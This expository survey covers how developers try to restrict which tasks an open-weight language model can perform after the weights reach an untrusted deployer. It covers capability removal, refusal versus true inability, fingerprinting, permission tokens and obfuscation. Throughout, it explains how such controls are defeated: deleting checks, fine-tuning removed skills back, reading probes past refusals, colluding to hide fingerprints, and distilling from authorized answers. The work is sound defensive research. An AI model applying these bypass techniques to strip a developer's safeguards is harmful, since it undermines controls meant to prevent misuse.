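# Controlling which tasks a language model can perform after its weights have been handed to an untrusted deployer

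## Developer, deployer and the threat model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly calculating with its weights, a very long list of numbers that its developer sets by training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models, called "open-weight" models, for anyone to download, while others license them to particular customers. In both cases, the recipient runs a copy on machines that the developer neither owns nor sees. Access control, which in computer security means deciding who may use what, here means deciding which kinds of work the model can do for the recipient.

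*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a hospital to motivate a scheme for encrypting parts of a model. The hospital wants help with medical questions but does not want patient records to leave the building, so it asks for a copy of the model instead of an account on the developer's servers. The developer is willing to provide medicine but not programming, perhaps because it sells programming separately or worries that someone on the hospital's network will produce malicious code. In this example, the hospital is the deployer, answering medical questions is its authorized task, and programming is an unauthorized task. Wishes like the hospital's are common. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitive data that has to stay on the premises and the lack of a reliable internet connection among the reasons for running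 models locally.

### What is in the copy

The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The calculation passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part made up of thousands of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation with weights of its own:

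output = outgoing weights × f(incoming weights · input + constant)

The function f is fixed and simple, and typically passes large values through and reduces negative ones to zero or nearly zero. Anyone can remove a neuron's contribution by setting its weights to zero. The rest of the model still runs, and whether it gets noticeably worse depends on the neuron. The file doesn't label any neuron as medical, so researchers have to infer what a neuron does, for instance by feeding the model medical text and program code and recording when the neuron responds.

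In training, the developer shows the model a stretch of text, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the real one more probable. The gradient gives this direction. Fine-tuning briefly continues the same procedure on a small, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning with an adapter takes even less computing, because the trainer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Toh and Jain (2026) recount in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that one team used an adapter to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large chat model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

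In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. In their experiments, and in those of Wang and colleagues, a dataset represents each capability, such as source code for programming or biomedical material for a medical subject. A copy of the model that does badly on the dataset may do better on a related task that the dataset doesn't cover. The boundaries between tasks are also partly a matter of choice, and Wang and colleagues advise developers to treat near-identical tasks, such as programming in Python and in Java, as one.

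### What each side can do

A threat model states who the adversary is and what they can do. Here the adversary is the deployer, who has full white-box access. Even if the hospital is honest as an institution, one employee with access to its servers has the same powers.

The hospital can read every weight that it has in usable form and record what each neuron does on any input. It can copy, edit and fine-tune the model, run it with no quota or log, and pass the result on to anyone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives much the same list for people who download open weights, and Toh and Jain add that a holder can combine the model with other models or connect it to tools. The hospital also owns the machine, so if the developer supplies a program that checks permissions before each answer, the hospital can delete the check.

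A neuron that the developer has encrypted is on the hospital's disk, but the hospital does not have it "in usable form" without the key. The developer may therefore still hold keys that it has not issued, as well as parts of the model that it never shipped. It also controls later versions, but Tse and colleagues observe that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people running copies choose to adopt it, so updates give the developer influence only over a deployer who wants the next version. A contract may also let the developer seek a penalty if it learns of a breach. None of these changes what the hospital can already use, so the developer has to decide what to make usable at the hand-over and again at each later delivery.

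Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard it is for a deployer to use these powers. Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, carrying out those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The barrier looks low for the hospital in any case, because it must already own machines that can run the model, and an adapter needs little more.

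### No permission, some permission, pooled permission

A deployer with no permission to use the model at all is easy to defend against. Wang and colleagues call this party a passive attacker, someone who has downloaded the encrypted file but has no key. Ordinary encryption is enough here because the whole model is unreadable without the key.

The hospital is harder to defend against because it is allowed to use some of the model's capabilities. It must receive enough of the model to answer medical questions well, including whatever medicine and programming have in common. It can then study the working part for as long as it likes and use it as a starting point for rebuilding the rest.

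Deployers can collude in two ways, which deserve different treatment. In the first, the hospital swaps copies with a software firm that has permission only for programming, so each gains the other's task. Wang and colleagues do not promise that their scheme prevents this, which seems fair, because the firm could write the hospital's programs for it however the model was designed. In the second, the hospital colludes with a law firm that has permission for legal questions. Neither is allowed to use programming, but combining their keys or model parts could give them access to it. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) states the general requirement that a coalition must not be able to perform a task that all its members lack. However, the coalitions in that paper pool only the answers they receive, whereas a hospital and a law firm with their own copies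 can pool weights.

Wang and colleagues argue that their scheme meets this requirement for two reasons. First, the keys are random and independent, so no collection of them yields another. Second, each task has enough neurons that no other task's key unlocks for the task to fail without them. The first claim rests on standard cryptography, but a developer has to establish the second empirically for each model and list of tasks.

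A single deployer can also get the effect of collusion by saving copies of the model from when it had different permissions. If the hospital had permission for programming last year and saved the unlocked copy, it can still use that copy for programming after the permission is revoked this year.

### The hosted alternative

If the hospital had taken an account, the weights would have stayed on computers the developer controlled, and the hospital would have sent questions and received answers. According to Toh and Jain, a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of use, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

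Anthropic's Fable 5 is a recent example of task control by a host. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the company launched the model in June 2026 with guardrails that route certain cybersecurity and biology queries to a different model, and released the same model without some of the safeguards under the name Mythos. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later retrained its classifier, a separate program that decides which requests to block, to flag far fewer harmless biology questions. By contrast, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports a later change to a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic made both changes on the host's side, without customers having to download a new model.

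Hosted and open-weight models also differ in how fully a developer can withdraw them. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as open weights and which has more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI can stop distributing that model, but it cannot reliably stop people from using the copies they already have.

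Research on hosted models has produced finer controls than a classifier. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) borrow the security principle of least privilege, under which each request gets only the access it needs, and build an adjustable setting that shrinks the range of calculations available to the model for that request. Vanagas and colleagues place many such settings inside one model and choose a combination for each user. These results depend on the host keeping control of the settings, so they do not carry over to the hospital's copy. Vanagas and colleagues limit their claims to users who see only outputs and acknowledge that the method does not withstand changes to the weights. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), a scheme that switches parts of a model on or off according to the user's authorization, assumes an adversary who cannot modify the weights, the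 program or the host machine, all of which the hospital can modify.

### The capability gap

Wang and colleagues express the developer's aim as two conditions. F(t) is the full model's score on task t, and C(t) is the score of the hospital's copy on the same task.

- For every authorized task t: F(t) − C(t) < γ(t)
- For every unauthorized task t: C(t) < δ(t)

γ (gamma) is the small loss in performance that the developer will tolerate on a permitted task, and δ (delta) is the maximum performance allowed on a forbidden one. The developer sets both separately for each task, so a dangerous task can have a lower maximum than a harmless one.

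Suppose the full model answers 84% of a set of medical questions correctly and solves 70% of a set of programming problems. The developer sets γ at 2 points for medicine and δ at 15% for programming. The hospital's copy scores 83% on medicine and 2% on programming. It meets both conditions because its medical loss of 1 point is below γ and its programming score is below δ. The capability gap, the difference between authorized and unauthorized performance, is 81 points in the copy, compared with 14 in the full model.

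The conditions apply to each task separately because an average would hide failures on individual tasks. If the hospital also had permission to translate, and its copy translated 12 points worse than the full model, the copy would still fail on translation even with an excellent medical score.

The right ceiling depends on what the score measures. Wang and colleagues measure the share of next tokens that a model predicts correctly. A score of zero is nearly unattainable for a working copy, because any language model has a general ability to continue text. After they locked programming in Gemma-2-27b, its score on program code fell from 82% to about 37%, and they judge that it could no longer write meaningful code. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, instead run the programs a model writes and count how many pass a set of tests. They warn that an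 edited model can go on producing plausible-looking code long after the code has stopped working. Their measure is better for a task like programming, and the hospital's invented scores are based on it.

### Refusal and inability

A copy could score 2% on programming because it cannot program or because its developer trained it to refuse. The difference matters when the deployer has white-box access, even though the score is the same. If the copy was trained to refuse, the calculations that produce working programs are still in the weights, and the hospital only has to get past the refusals.

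Proud and Fram measured the difference on simple facts. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions, such as one asking for the capital of Canada. They then had a much smaller model propose candidate answers and, for each candidate, compared the probabilities that the refusing model gave to "Yes" and "No". When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, against 96.2% for the untouched model. The method is not a good attack, because over all 159 facts its picks were no more accurate than the small model's own majority answer, but the result is strong evidence that the facts survived the training. Further experiments used a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of a subject instead of teaching refusal. With the deepest edits, the models ranked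 possible completions poorly, yet the Yes-or-No test still found the right answer for every fact.

Vanagas and colleagues distinguish a filter, which withholds an answer but leaves the capability intact, from a gate, which removes the capability. To tell them apart, they train a probe, a small program that tries to read the answer from the model's internal state. If the model's outputs are at chance level but the probe still finds the answer, the control is a filter. Unlike a customer of a hosted model, the hospital can see this internal state.

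### Testing what an adversary could bring out

The ceiling should therefore apply to elicited performance, the best score that someone gets out of the copy after trying, rather than to C(t), the score of the copy as delivered. Proud and Fram require the worst case, over a stated set of attacks within a stated budget and over several question formats, to stay below the ceiling. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) fine-tune each model on the forbidden task at several learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and keep the highest result. Roland and colleagues fine-tune on one fixed sample of about half a million tokens for each forbidden subject and keep the best version produced. They say that this represents a limited adversary.

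A threat model has to limit the deployer's data and computing power, because a deployer with enough of both can teach programming to a model that never learned it, or train a new model from scratch. That limit means little by itself, so the protected model should be compared with one that never learned the task, under the same attack. Researchers build this reference model by filtering the training data, and Lee and colleagues call it an oracle.

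Their experiment shows why the comparison has to come after the attack. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design, the oracle, on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. Judged only by its behavior at delivery, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the imitator relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the forbidden skills. The models were tiny by current standards, so the speeds may not carry over to large ones, but the results still show that two models can behave the same without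 being equally unable to do a task.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain mathematically why fine-tuning can raise a forbidden score that starts low. After one small step of fine-tuning, the score changes by roughly the step size multiplied by the overlap between the direction in which the attacker's data pushes the weights and the direction in which the score rises. The current score does not appear in that product, and the overlap can be large even when the score is near zero.

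Their definition of a successful attack is more questionable. The attacker must raise the forbidden ability above a threshold while keeping the model useful for ordinary work. They require this because a model that loses its ordinary abilities may merely have fitted the attacker's data. But the hospital can keep two copies, one for medicine and one that it has ruined for everything except programming. The comparison with a never-trained model addresses their concern better, since the never-trained model can fit the attacker's data too.

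The next example combines these ideas, again with invented numbers. Copy A is the hospital's copy described earlier, and Copy B is an alternative the developer might have shipped.

| | Medical questions | Programming, as delivered | Programming, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 84% | 70% | 71% |
| Copy A | 83% | 2% | 52% |
| Copy B | 83% | 6% | 12% |
| Never trained on programming | 82% | 1% | 9% |

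Copy A looks better on delivery, but after fine-tuning it exceeds the 15% ceiling, and its gap falls from 81 points to 31 if the hospital keeps an untouched copy for medicine. Copy B stays under the ceiling after fine-tuning, with a gap of 71 points, and ends 3 points above the model trained without any programs.

In the table, the never-trained model also loses 2 points in medicine, but the developer tolerates only a loss of less than 2, so the reference for true inability fails the condition on authorized tasks. This can happen in practice. *Position* (2026), a paper on the proper meaning of "machine unlearning", argues that if the forbidden data contributed to some other ability, a model equivalent to one that never saw the data must lose that ability as well. If practice with programs makes a model better at, say, reading tables of laboratory results, the developer cannot have both the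 full model's medical score and complete ignorance of programming, and has to take this into account when choosing γ.

Even a copy that never learned a task may do some of it with help. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them effectively when given a document containing the answer. A fair test of whether the hospital's copy can program would therefore include giving it a programming manual.

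### Why control is hard

Developers can release a model's weights at any time, but, as Tse and colleagues note, they cannot take them back, because others already have copies. The deployer can remove any filter or check that runs beside the model, since it is software on the deployer's own machine. Tasks share neurons, so removing everything that programming uses will damage medicine, while keeping everything that medicine uses will leave some programming ability behind. Removed abilities also come back with training, even on harmless material. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), which presents a method for keeping one domain and suppressing the rest, reports that fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instructions raised the success rate of attacks to about 40%. A forbidden task may also be very close to a permitted one. Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge for making vaccines overlaps with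 the knowledge for making biological weapons, so a hospital with full permission for medicine may already have part of what the developer most wants to withhold.

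## License terms and fingerprints that reveal a breach

The simplest way to limit the hospital's use of its copy is a license that allows medical questions and forbids programming. The license doesn't change the weights, so the capability gap stays at the full model's 14 points. Whether the hospital complies then depends on what it expects to lose by breaking the license. Suppose programming with the model would save it $1 million, and the penalty is $10 million. A purely self-interested hospital complies only if it thinks the developer has more than a 10% chance of discovering the breach and collecting the penalty.

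### Llama and its military-use ban

Common open-source licenses such as MIT and Apache mainly cover copying and redistribution and don't restrict how recipients use the work. Meta's license for its open-weight Llama models prohibits military use. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Llama models were still used for Chinese military purposes. They conclude that licenses are often hard to enforce, and that governments should worry more about who can technically obtain the weights than about the legal terms.

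One alleged breach can't show how often licenses fail, since nobody reports on the deployers who comply. But it does show when the hospital's calculation no longer holds. Meta publishes Llama for download and can't see what happens to the copies, so it is unlikely to discover a breach and even less likely to collect a penalty from a foreign army. The hospital, by contrast, signed under its own name, has assets that a court can reach, and employs people who might report it. A license probably restrains the hospital fairly well as an institution, but restrains a single employee with server access much less.

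Tse and colleagues note that when someone modifies a model and uploads it to a public platform, the original use restrictions do not reliably still apply to the new copy. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal "provider" if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Responsibility for harm from smaller modifications is still unsettled.

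### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 a contract dispute led Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) to tell courts what Anthropic can do to a model inside the Department's closed network. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Department from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the history from the appeals court's opinion. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on February 26. In March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Department ordered its removal within 180 days.

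In a filing quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government warned that Anthropic could disable its technology, or change the model's behavior, before or during military operations. Anthropic replied in an April filing, described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that after deployment it cannot see how the model is used, has no technical means of controlling it and has no "kill switch". It added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

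The two sides disagreed less about the technical facts than these filings suggest. S&P Global reports that at a hearing in the parallel California case, Anthropic's lawyer said the company could not alter Claude's functions or cut off access once the model was on government systems, and the government's lawyer did not dispute this. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Department's consent, although an audit was under way. The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might manipulate a future update.

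Kelley's (2026) *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* reports that in August the California judge found one designation of Anthropic to be unlawful retaliation. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority responded to the point about the kill switch by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior in each new version, and that the Department can't use systems "trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law covered deliberate subversion and deception, and that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions does neither. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

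In this record, both sides thought Anthropic had little power over the delivered copy. The majority thought the company's influence lay in the next version, which matters only to a customer who wants one. According to Anthropic's complaint, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Department's classified systems. The Department still chose to remove it rather than accept the restrictions.

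A developer without visibility also can't tell whether a customer is keeping to the terms, and asking can create distrust. The Department said it distrusted Anthropic partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. The dispute does not settle what a customer with full white-box access could do, because the arguments were about Anthropic's reach into the network, not the Department's ability to edit or retrain Claude.

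### Fingerprints in OML 1.0

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to detect some breaches without relying on the deployer's word. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal" and refers to a model that people can run locally but only with the owner's authorization. Cheng, Contente and colleagues consider several ways of approaching that goal. They built and tested one, OML 1.0, which leaves the copy fully usable but is meant to make unauthorized use expensive.

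Before handing over the model, the developer fine-tunes it on secret question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, until it gives the chosen answer to each question. Cheng and colleagues call the question a "key", though it doesn't grant access to the model. The deployer, which in this scheme sells answers to the public, signs a license and pays a deposit. It must then get signed permission from an auditing platform for every query it serves, and the platform keeps a record.

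A prober poses as an ordinary customer and sends one of the secret questions. If the service returns the secret answer, the platform looks for a matching permission. If it finds none, the deployer has run the licensed model without permission and loses its deposit.

Suppose the deployer skips authorization on a share a of its queries, chosen at random. One probe misses the breach with probability 1 − a, so for n independent probes:

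probability that all n probes miss = (1 − a)ⁿ

A deployer that skips 5% of its queries has a 95% chance of escaping one probe, about a 60% chance of escaping ten, and about a 0.6% chance of escaping a hundred (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). If it skips only 1%, it has a 37% chance of escaping a hundred probes, and the prober needs about 460 for a 99% chance of detection.

Each fingerprint question works only once, because after a probe the deployer may recognize it and train the model to stop giving the expected answer. The number of fingerprints therefore limits how often anyone can check the copy during the license term. A thousand fingerprints allow ten rounds of a hundred probes each.

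### How many fingerprints a model can hold

Cheng and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. Random strings of tokens are convenient secret questions because they interfere little with the model's other abilities, but a deployer can easily filter them out. Questions in natural language are harder to spot, but training on them lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice tests. Averaging the model's weights with those of the original model during training recovered much of the lost accuracy. With this averaging, the model held up to 1,024 natural-language fingerprints while keeping high accuracy.

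They then fine-tuned fingerprinted models for three passes over Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 instructions, as a deployer might for ordinary business reasons.

| Fingerprints planted | Still working after fine-tuning | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

Planting more fingerprints has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 adds only 459 that survive, and at 8,192 a prober who doesn't know which ones survived wastes most of the questions on fingerprints that no longer work. At 1,024 the loss is tolerable. If 70% of the fingerprints still work, a probe catches the 5% cheat with probability 3.5% instead of 5%, and the chance that a hundred probes all miss rises from 0.6% to about 3%.

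These figures come from harmless fine-tuning. A deployer trying to remove the fingerprints would choose training for that purpose, and the Alpaca test does not measure how many fingerprints would survive it.

Fingerprints can also fail without any change to the weights, because many services add standing instructions to every customer's question. With ten such instructions, the base model gave the secret answer 62% of the time. Training the fingerprints together with a different set of instructions raised this to 99% but lowered the model's average score on the ordinary tests from 0.55 to 0.46. For a version of Mistral already trained to follow instructions, the same method raised the rate from 47% to 98% without lowering its test score.

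Colluding deployers have a stronger attack. If two of them hold copies with different fingerprints, they can run every query through both and refuse to answer when the outputs differ, so no secret answer gets out. Cheng and colleagues respond by planting each fingerprint in many copies. To catch two colluders, the developer divides the copies into three groups and, for each group, plants one fingerprint in every copy outside it. At least one group contains neither of the colluders' copies, so both copies carry the fingerprint planted outside that group. Both give the same secret answer, and the colluders let it through. The prober can then rule out that group and repeat the search with a new division.

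If the developer could add fingerprints during the search, finding K colluders among N copies would take at most K(K + 1) log₂ N questions. With a thousand copies, that is about 60 questions for two colluders and about 1,100 for ten. The latter is roughly the number of fingerprints the 7B model held without much harm. In practice, the developer must plant all the fingerprints before delivery, which requires random groupings and more fingerprints. The defense therefore looks practical against small coalitions but doubtful at this model size against groups of ten, the largest size Cheng and colleagues suggest planning for.

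### Breaches that a prober cannot see

The formula assumes that the deployer cheats at random. A deployer could instead obtain permission for every query from a stranger and skip that step only for customers it has known for years. It would pass every probe, even if those customers made up half its business.

The hospital does not need this trick, because its staff use the copy on an internal network that an outside prober cannot query. If the hospital had to request permission for each query, it would also have to tell an outside platform about its queries, although it wanted a local copy to keep patient records in the building. Cheng and colleagues write in their comparison of methods that fingerprinting stops being private for users once the owner uses it to charge for the model.

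Fingerprints also identify the model, not the task. A secret answer proves that a service runs a certain licensed copy, but not whether its customers use it for medicine or programming. If the license covers only medicine, a prober could test for a breach by also sending the service an ordinary programming problem. A working program, together with a secret answer, would be good evidence of a forbidden use. But this test would only catch a firm that openly sells programming, and would miss one whose own engineers use the copy in private.

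Even a successful probe detects a breach only after it has happened, so Cheng and colleagues call the protection "next-day security". This is adequate when the breach is an unpaid fee, because a forfeited deposit can cover the loss. It is less suitable for malicious code, which may do its damage before anyone checks.

### Gated downloads and identity checks

A developer that can't monitor the copy can still choose who receives it. An ordinary open-weight release reaches every kind of user at once, from hobbyists to well-funded attackers. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider intermediate options for riskier models, such as access for vetted researchers or downloads restricted to approved users. Their example is GLM-5.3 from Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote their framework. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then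 opened broader access through its servers, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but the developer can no longer control who receives the model once the weights are public.

Tse and colleagues see identity checks and monitoring by distribution platforms and later deployers as the main ways left to control weights that have already been released. People find and download most such models on Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, so these sites are natural places to check identities. They can also examine the modified versions that users upload. Researchers have methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, and for marking weights so that copies stay recognizable. A determined person can defeat both kinds of method with some effort.

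An identity check controls who receives the model, but not which tasks they use it for. An approved hospital receives the whole model, including its ability to program. The check does make the licensee a known party with a reputation, and perhaps a deposit, to lose, which raises the expected loss from a breach. It also allows each approved recipient to be given a copy with its own set of fingerprints. If one copy later turns up behind a public service, someone who probes the service may be able to work out whose it was.

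A single approved recipient can defeat the developer's check by passing on the weights, because the people who download them from that recipient are never checked. Similarly, Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result, which ordinary users can then run without any skill.

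## The OML definition of controlled distribution and its proven limits

Cheng and colleagues designed fingerprints as a practical substitute for a stronger form of control, in which the hospital runs the model on its own machines but the model answers a question well only if the developer has approved that question.

Suppose a doctor types a question, x. The hospital's software computes a short string from it, h(x), and sends only this string to the developer. Cheng and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment for h. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the hospital can't later pretend that a different question was inside, and the developer can't read the question. If the developer approves the request, it uses a secret key k to compute a permission token:

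pₓ = σ(h(x), k)

The function σ (sigma) can be a digital signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The hospital then gives the model both the question and the permission. Each permission is valid for only one question, so the hospital can't reuse it for another or collect permissions before it knows what it will ask.

Let M(x) be the original model's answer, and L(x, p) the locked copy's answer when it receives permission p. The developer picks a way to measure the distance between two answers. An ideal scheme meets three conditions:

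- Fidelity: the distance between L(x, pₓ) and M(x) is at most ε_utility.
- Protection: for any invalid p, the distance between L(x, p) and M(x) is more than ε_robust.
- Overhead: running L(x, pₓ) costs at most (1 + ε_overhead) times as much as running M(x).

ε_robust must be larger than ε_utility, so that an unapproved answer is always worse than an approved one. An ε_overhead of 0.1 lets the locked copy cost 10% more to run. Fidelity and protection play the same roles as γ and δ did earlier, but they apply to every single answer instead of a score on a whole task.

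If the hospital could not get around the lock, this scheme would solve two problems that an ordinary copy leaves unsolved. The developer could revoke access by no longer issuing permissions, and an old saved copy could not answer new questions. If the hospital and the law firm pooled everything they had, they would still have no permission for a programming question.

### A check that the hospital can delete

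The obvious way to build such a copy is to wrap a signature check around the model:

L(x, p) = M(x) if p is a valid signature on h(x); otherwise an error message

Nobody can forge the signature, but the hospital can run the model without one. One line of the program decides whether to run the model, and the hospital can delete that line or load the same weights into a different program. Cheng and colleagues use this example to argue that the developer has to build the check into the model's own calculations, so that removing the check ruins the calculations.

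They define success through two games. In both, the adversary holds the whole locked copy and obtains permissions for up to N questions.

- Extraction: the adversary builds a free-standing model that needs no permissions. It wins if this model's answer to a fresh, randomly drawn question is within ε_utility of the original's.
- Forgery: the adversary sees a fresh question and makes up a permission for it. It wins if the locked copy then answers within ε_utility of the original.

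A scheme is secure for a given N and computing time if every adversary within those limits has at most a small, stated chance of winning.

The extraction game does not fit task control very well, because it tests the adversary on a fresh question drawn from the general mix of questions. If 5% of that mix is programming, a hospital that has extracted a model that programs perfectly but does nothing else wins only about 5% of the time. A version for tasks would give the adversary permissions for medical questions only, then test it only on programming. It would also need to make winning easier, because a stolen model that narrowly misses ε_utility counts as a failed attack but may still write working programs.

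### What Cheng and colleagues prove

The first theorem is that no scheme is perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized queries. If the number of possible queries is finite, the adversary can submit them all and store the answers in a table. Otherwise, it can sample queries at random and fit a function to the answers, and the function's error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. Nobody could build the table for a language model in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token prompts.

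The proof also assumes that the developer approves every question. If the developer never approves programming questions, the deployer gets no programming answers to copy. But if permissions are signatures, an adversary with unlimited computing power can still get those answers by trying every possible permission until one passes. Any real scheme therefore has to rely on limits to the deployer's computing power and budget.

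The second theorem is more hopeful, and depends on a kind of obfuscation. To obfuscate a program is to rewrite it so that it computes the same thing but nobody can make sense of how. Ideally, the rewritten program would reveal no more than a sealed box that answers queries. According to *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025), the work that formalized this ideal also proved that it is unachievable in general, and proposed a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, write the requirement compactly:

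If Γ₀ and Γ₁ compute the same function, then Obf(Γ₀) ≈ Obf(Γ₁)

Here ≈ means that no efficient procedure can tell the two results apart. The usual definition also requires Γ₀ and Γ₁ to be the same size.

Cheng and colleagues state that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists for the model's class, and nobody can forge the signatures, then some construction resists both extraction and forgery. The construction takes the deletable check, replaces its error message with useless noise, and obfuscates the whole program before delivery.

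The obfuscated program computes the same function as the original, so anyone who gets a good answer to an unapproved question by supplying a permission must have forged a signature.

The argument about extraction is weaker. Cheng and colleagues compare the program with an equivalent one in which the check is already hard to separate from the model. A method that stripped the check from the first would also have to work on the second, or else it would tell the two apart. But they assume that the second program exists instead of constructing it. iO guarantees that the delivered program hides its check as well as any equivalent program of similar size. If the hospital could strip the check from every such program, obfuscation would not help, so the theorem does not establish that the check is hard to remove.

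### Learning a model from its authorized answers

The third theorem is about a hospital that leaves the lock alone and trains a new model on the answers it has legitimately received. Suppose the original function belongs to a known family whose complexity is D (its "pseudo-dimension", roughly how many independent values functions in the family can be made to fit). The outputs lie between 0 and 1, the authorized questions are independent random draws, and the adversary can find the function in the family that fits the answers best. Then its mean squared error is at most ε, except with probability q, once the number of answers N satisfies

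N ≥ C × (D + log(1/q)) / ε²

where C is a constant. As an illustration, let C be 1, D be 1,000 and q be 5%.

| Mean squared error, ε | Sufficient number of answers, N |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,300 |
| 0.05 | 401,200 |
| 0.025 | 1,604,800 |

Halving ε quadruples the number of answers needed. Since ε is a squared error, halving the typical error means dividing ε by four, which takes 16 times as many answers. For yes-or-no classification, the number grows only as about 1/ε, so halving the error rate slightly more than doubles the number of answers.

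Cheng and colleagues conclude that the developer must cap the number of authorized answers below this level. The cap is necessary but does not guarantee safety, because the theorem gives a number of answers at which learning succeeds, and a better learner may need fewer. The theorem is also a poor guide to actual numbers for large models. D would probably be in the billions for a model with billions of weights, and the formula would then require hundreds of billions of answers at ε = 0.1. A hospital could probably get a useful imitation from far fewer by fine-tuning another open-weight model on the answers, because that model is already trained. However, finding the best-fitting function in such a large family may be computationally infeasible.

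The developer can make learning expensive by charging for permissions. At five cents each, 401,200 answers would cost about $20,000, plus the cost of training. But no lock removes the problem. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), who propose splitting a model between a trusted and an untrusted computer in *SLIP*, point out that this kind of copying exploits the intended use of a service and so can compromise a system at any security level.

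For task control, the damage from this attack depends on which answers the developer has authorized. If they are all medical, the hospital learns to imitate the model's medical answers and keeps that ability after the developer stops issuing permissions, but it learns little programming. So the attack threatens revocation and payment more than it threatens the ban on programming, as long as the developer can tell which questions are medical.

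### Software obfuscation

Developers can already use weaker forms of obfuscation, such as renaming variables, adding fake branches, scrambling the order of operations and building the permission check into the model itself. One of Cheng and colleagues' examples changes the function inside each neuron. Normally the function returns the larger of its input and zero. In the locked copy, it returns the larger of its input and 1 − v, where v is 1 for a valid permission and 0 for an invalid one. A valid permission therefore leaves the neuron working as before, while an invalid one keeps its output from falling below 1, and the resulting errors spread from layer to layer.

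This is harder to remove than a single line, but the hospital can undo it by setting v to 1 everywhere it appears. The developer's only defense is to disguise v, and the hospital can watch the program run for as long as it likes. Cheng and colleagues rate the added computation as negligible and the security as low, and they expect a dedicated team to break any such scheme eventually.

Breaking obfuscation may now take less effort than it used to. Researchers at the security company Elastic, working with Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, report that language models can break some kinds of obfuscation in a reasonable amount of time. They expect the makers of obfuscation tools to adapt.

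### Computing on encrypted weights

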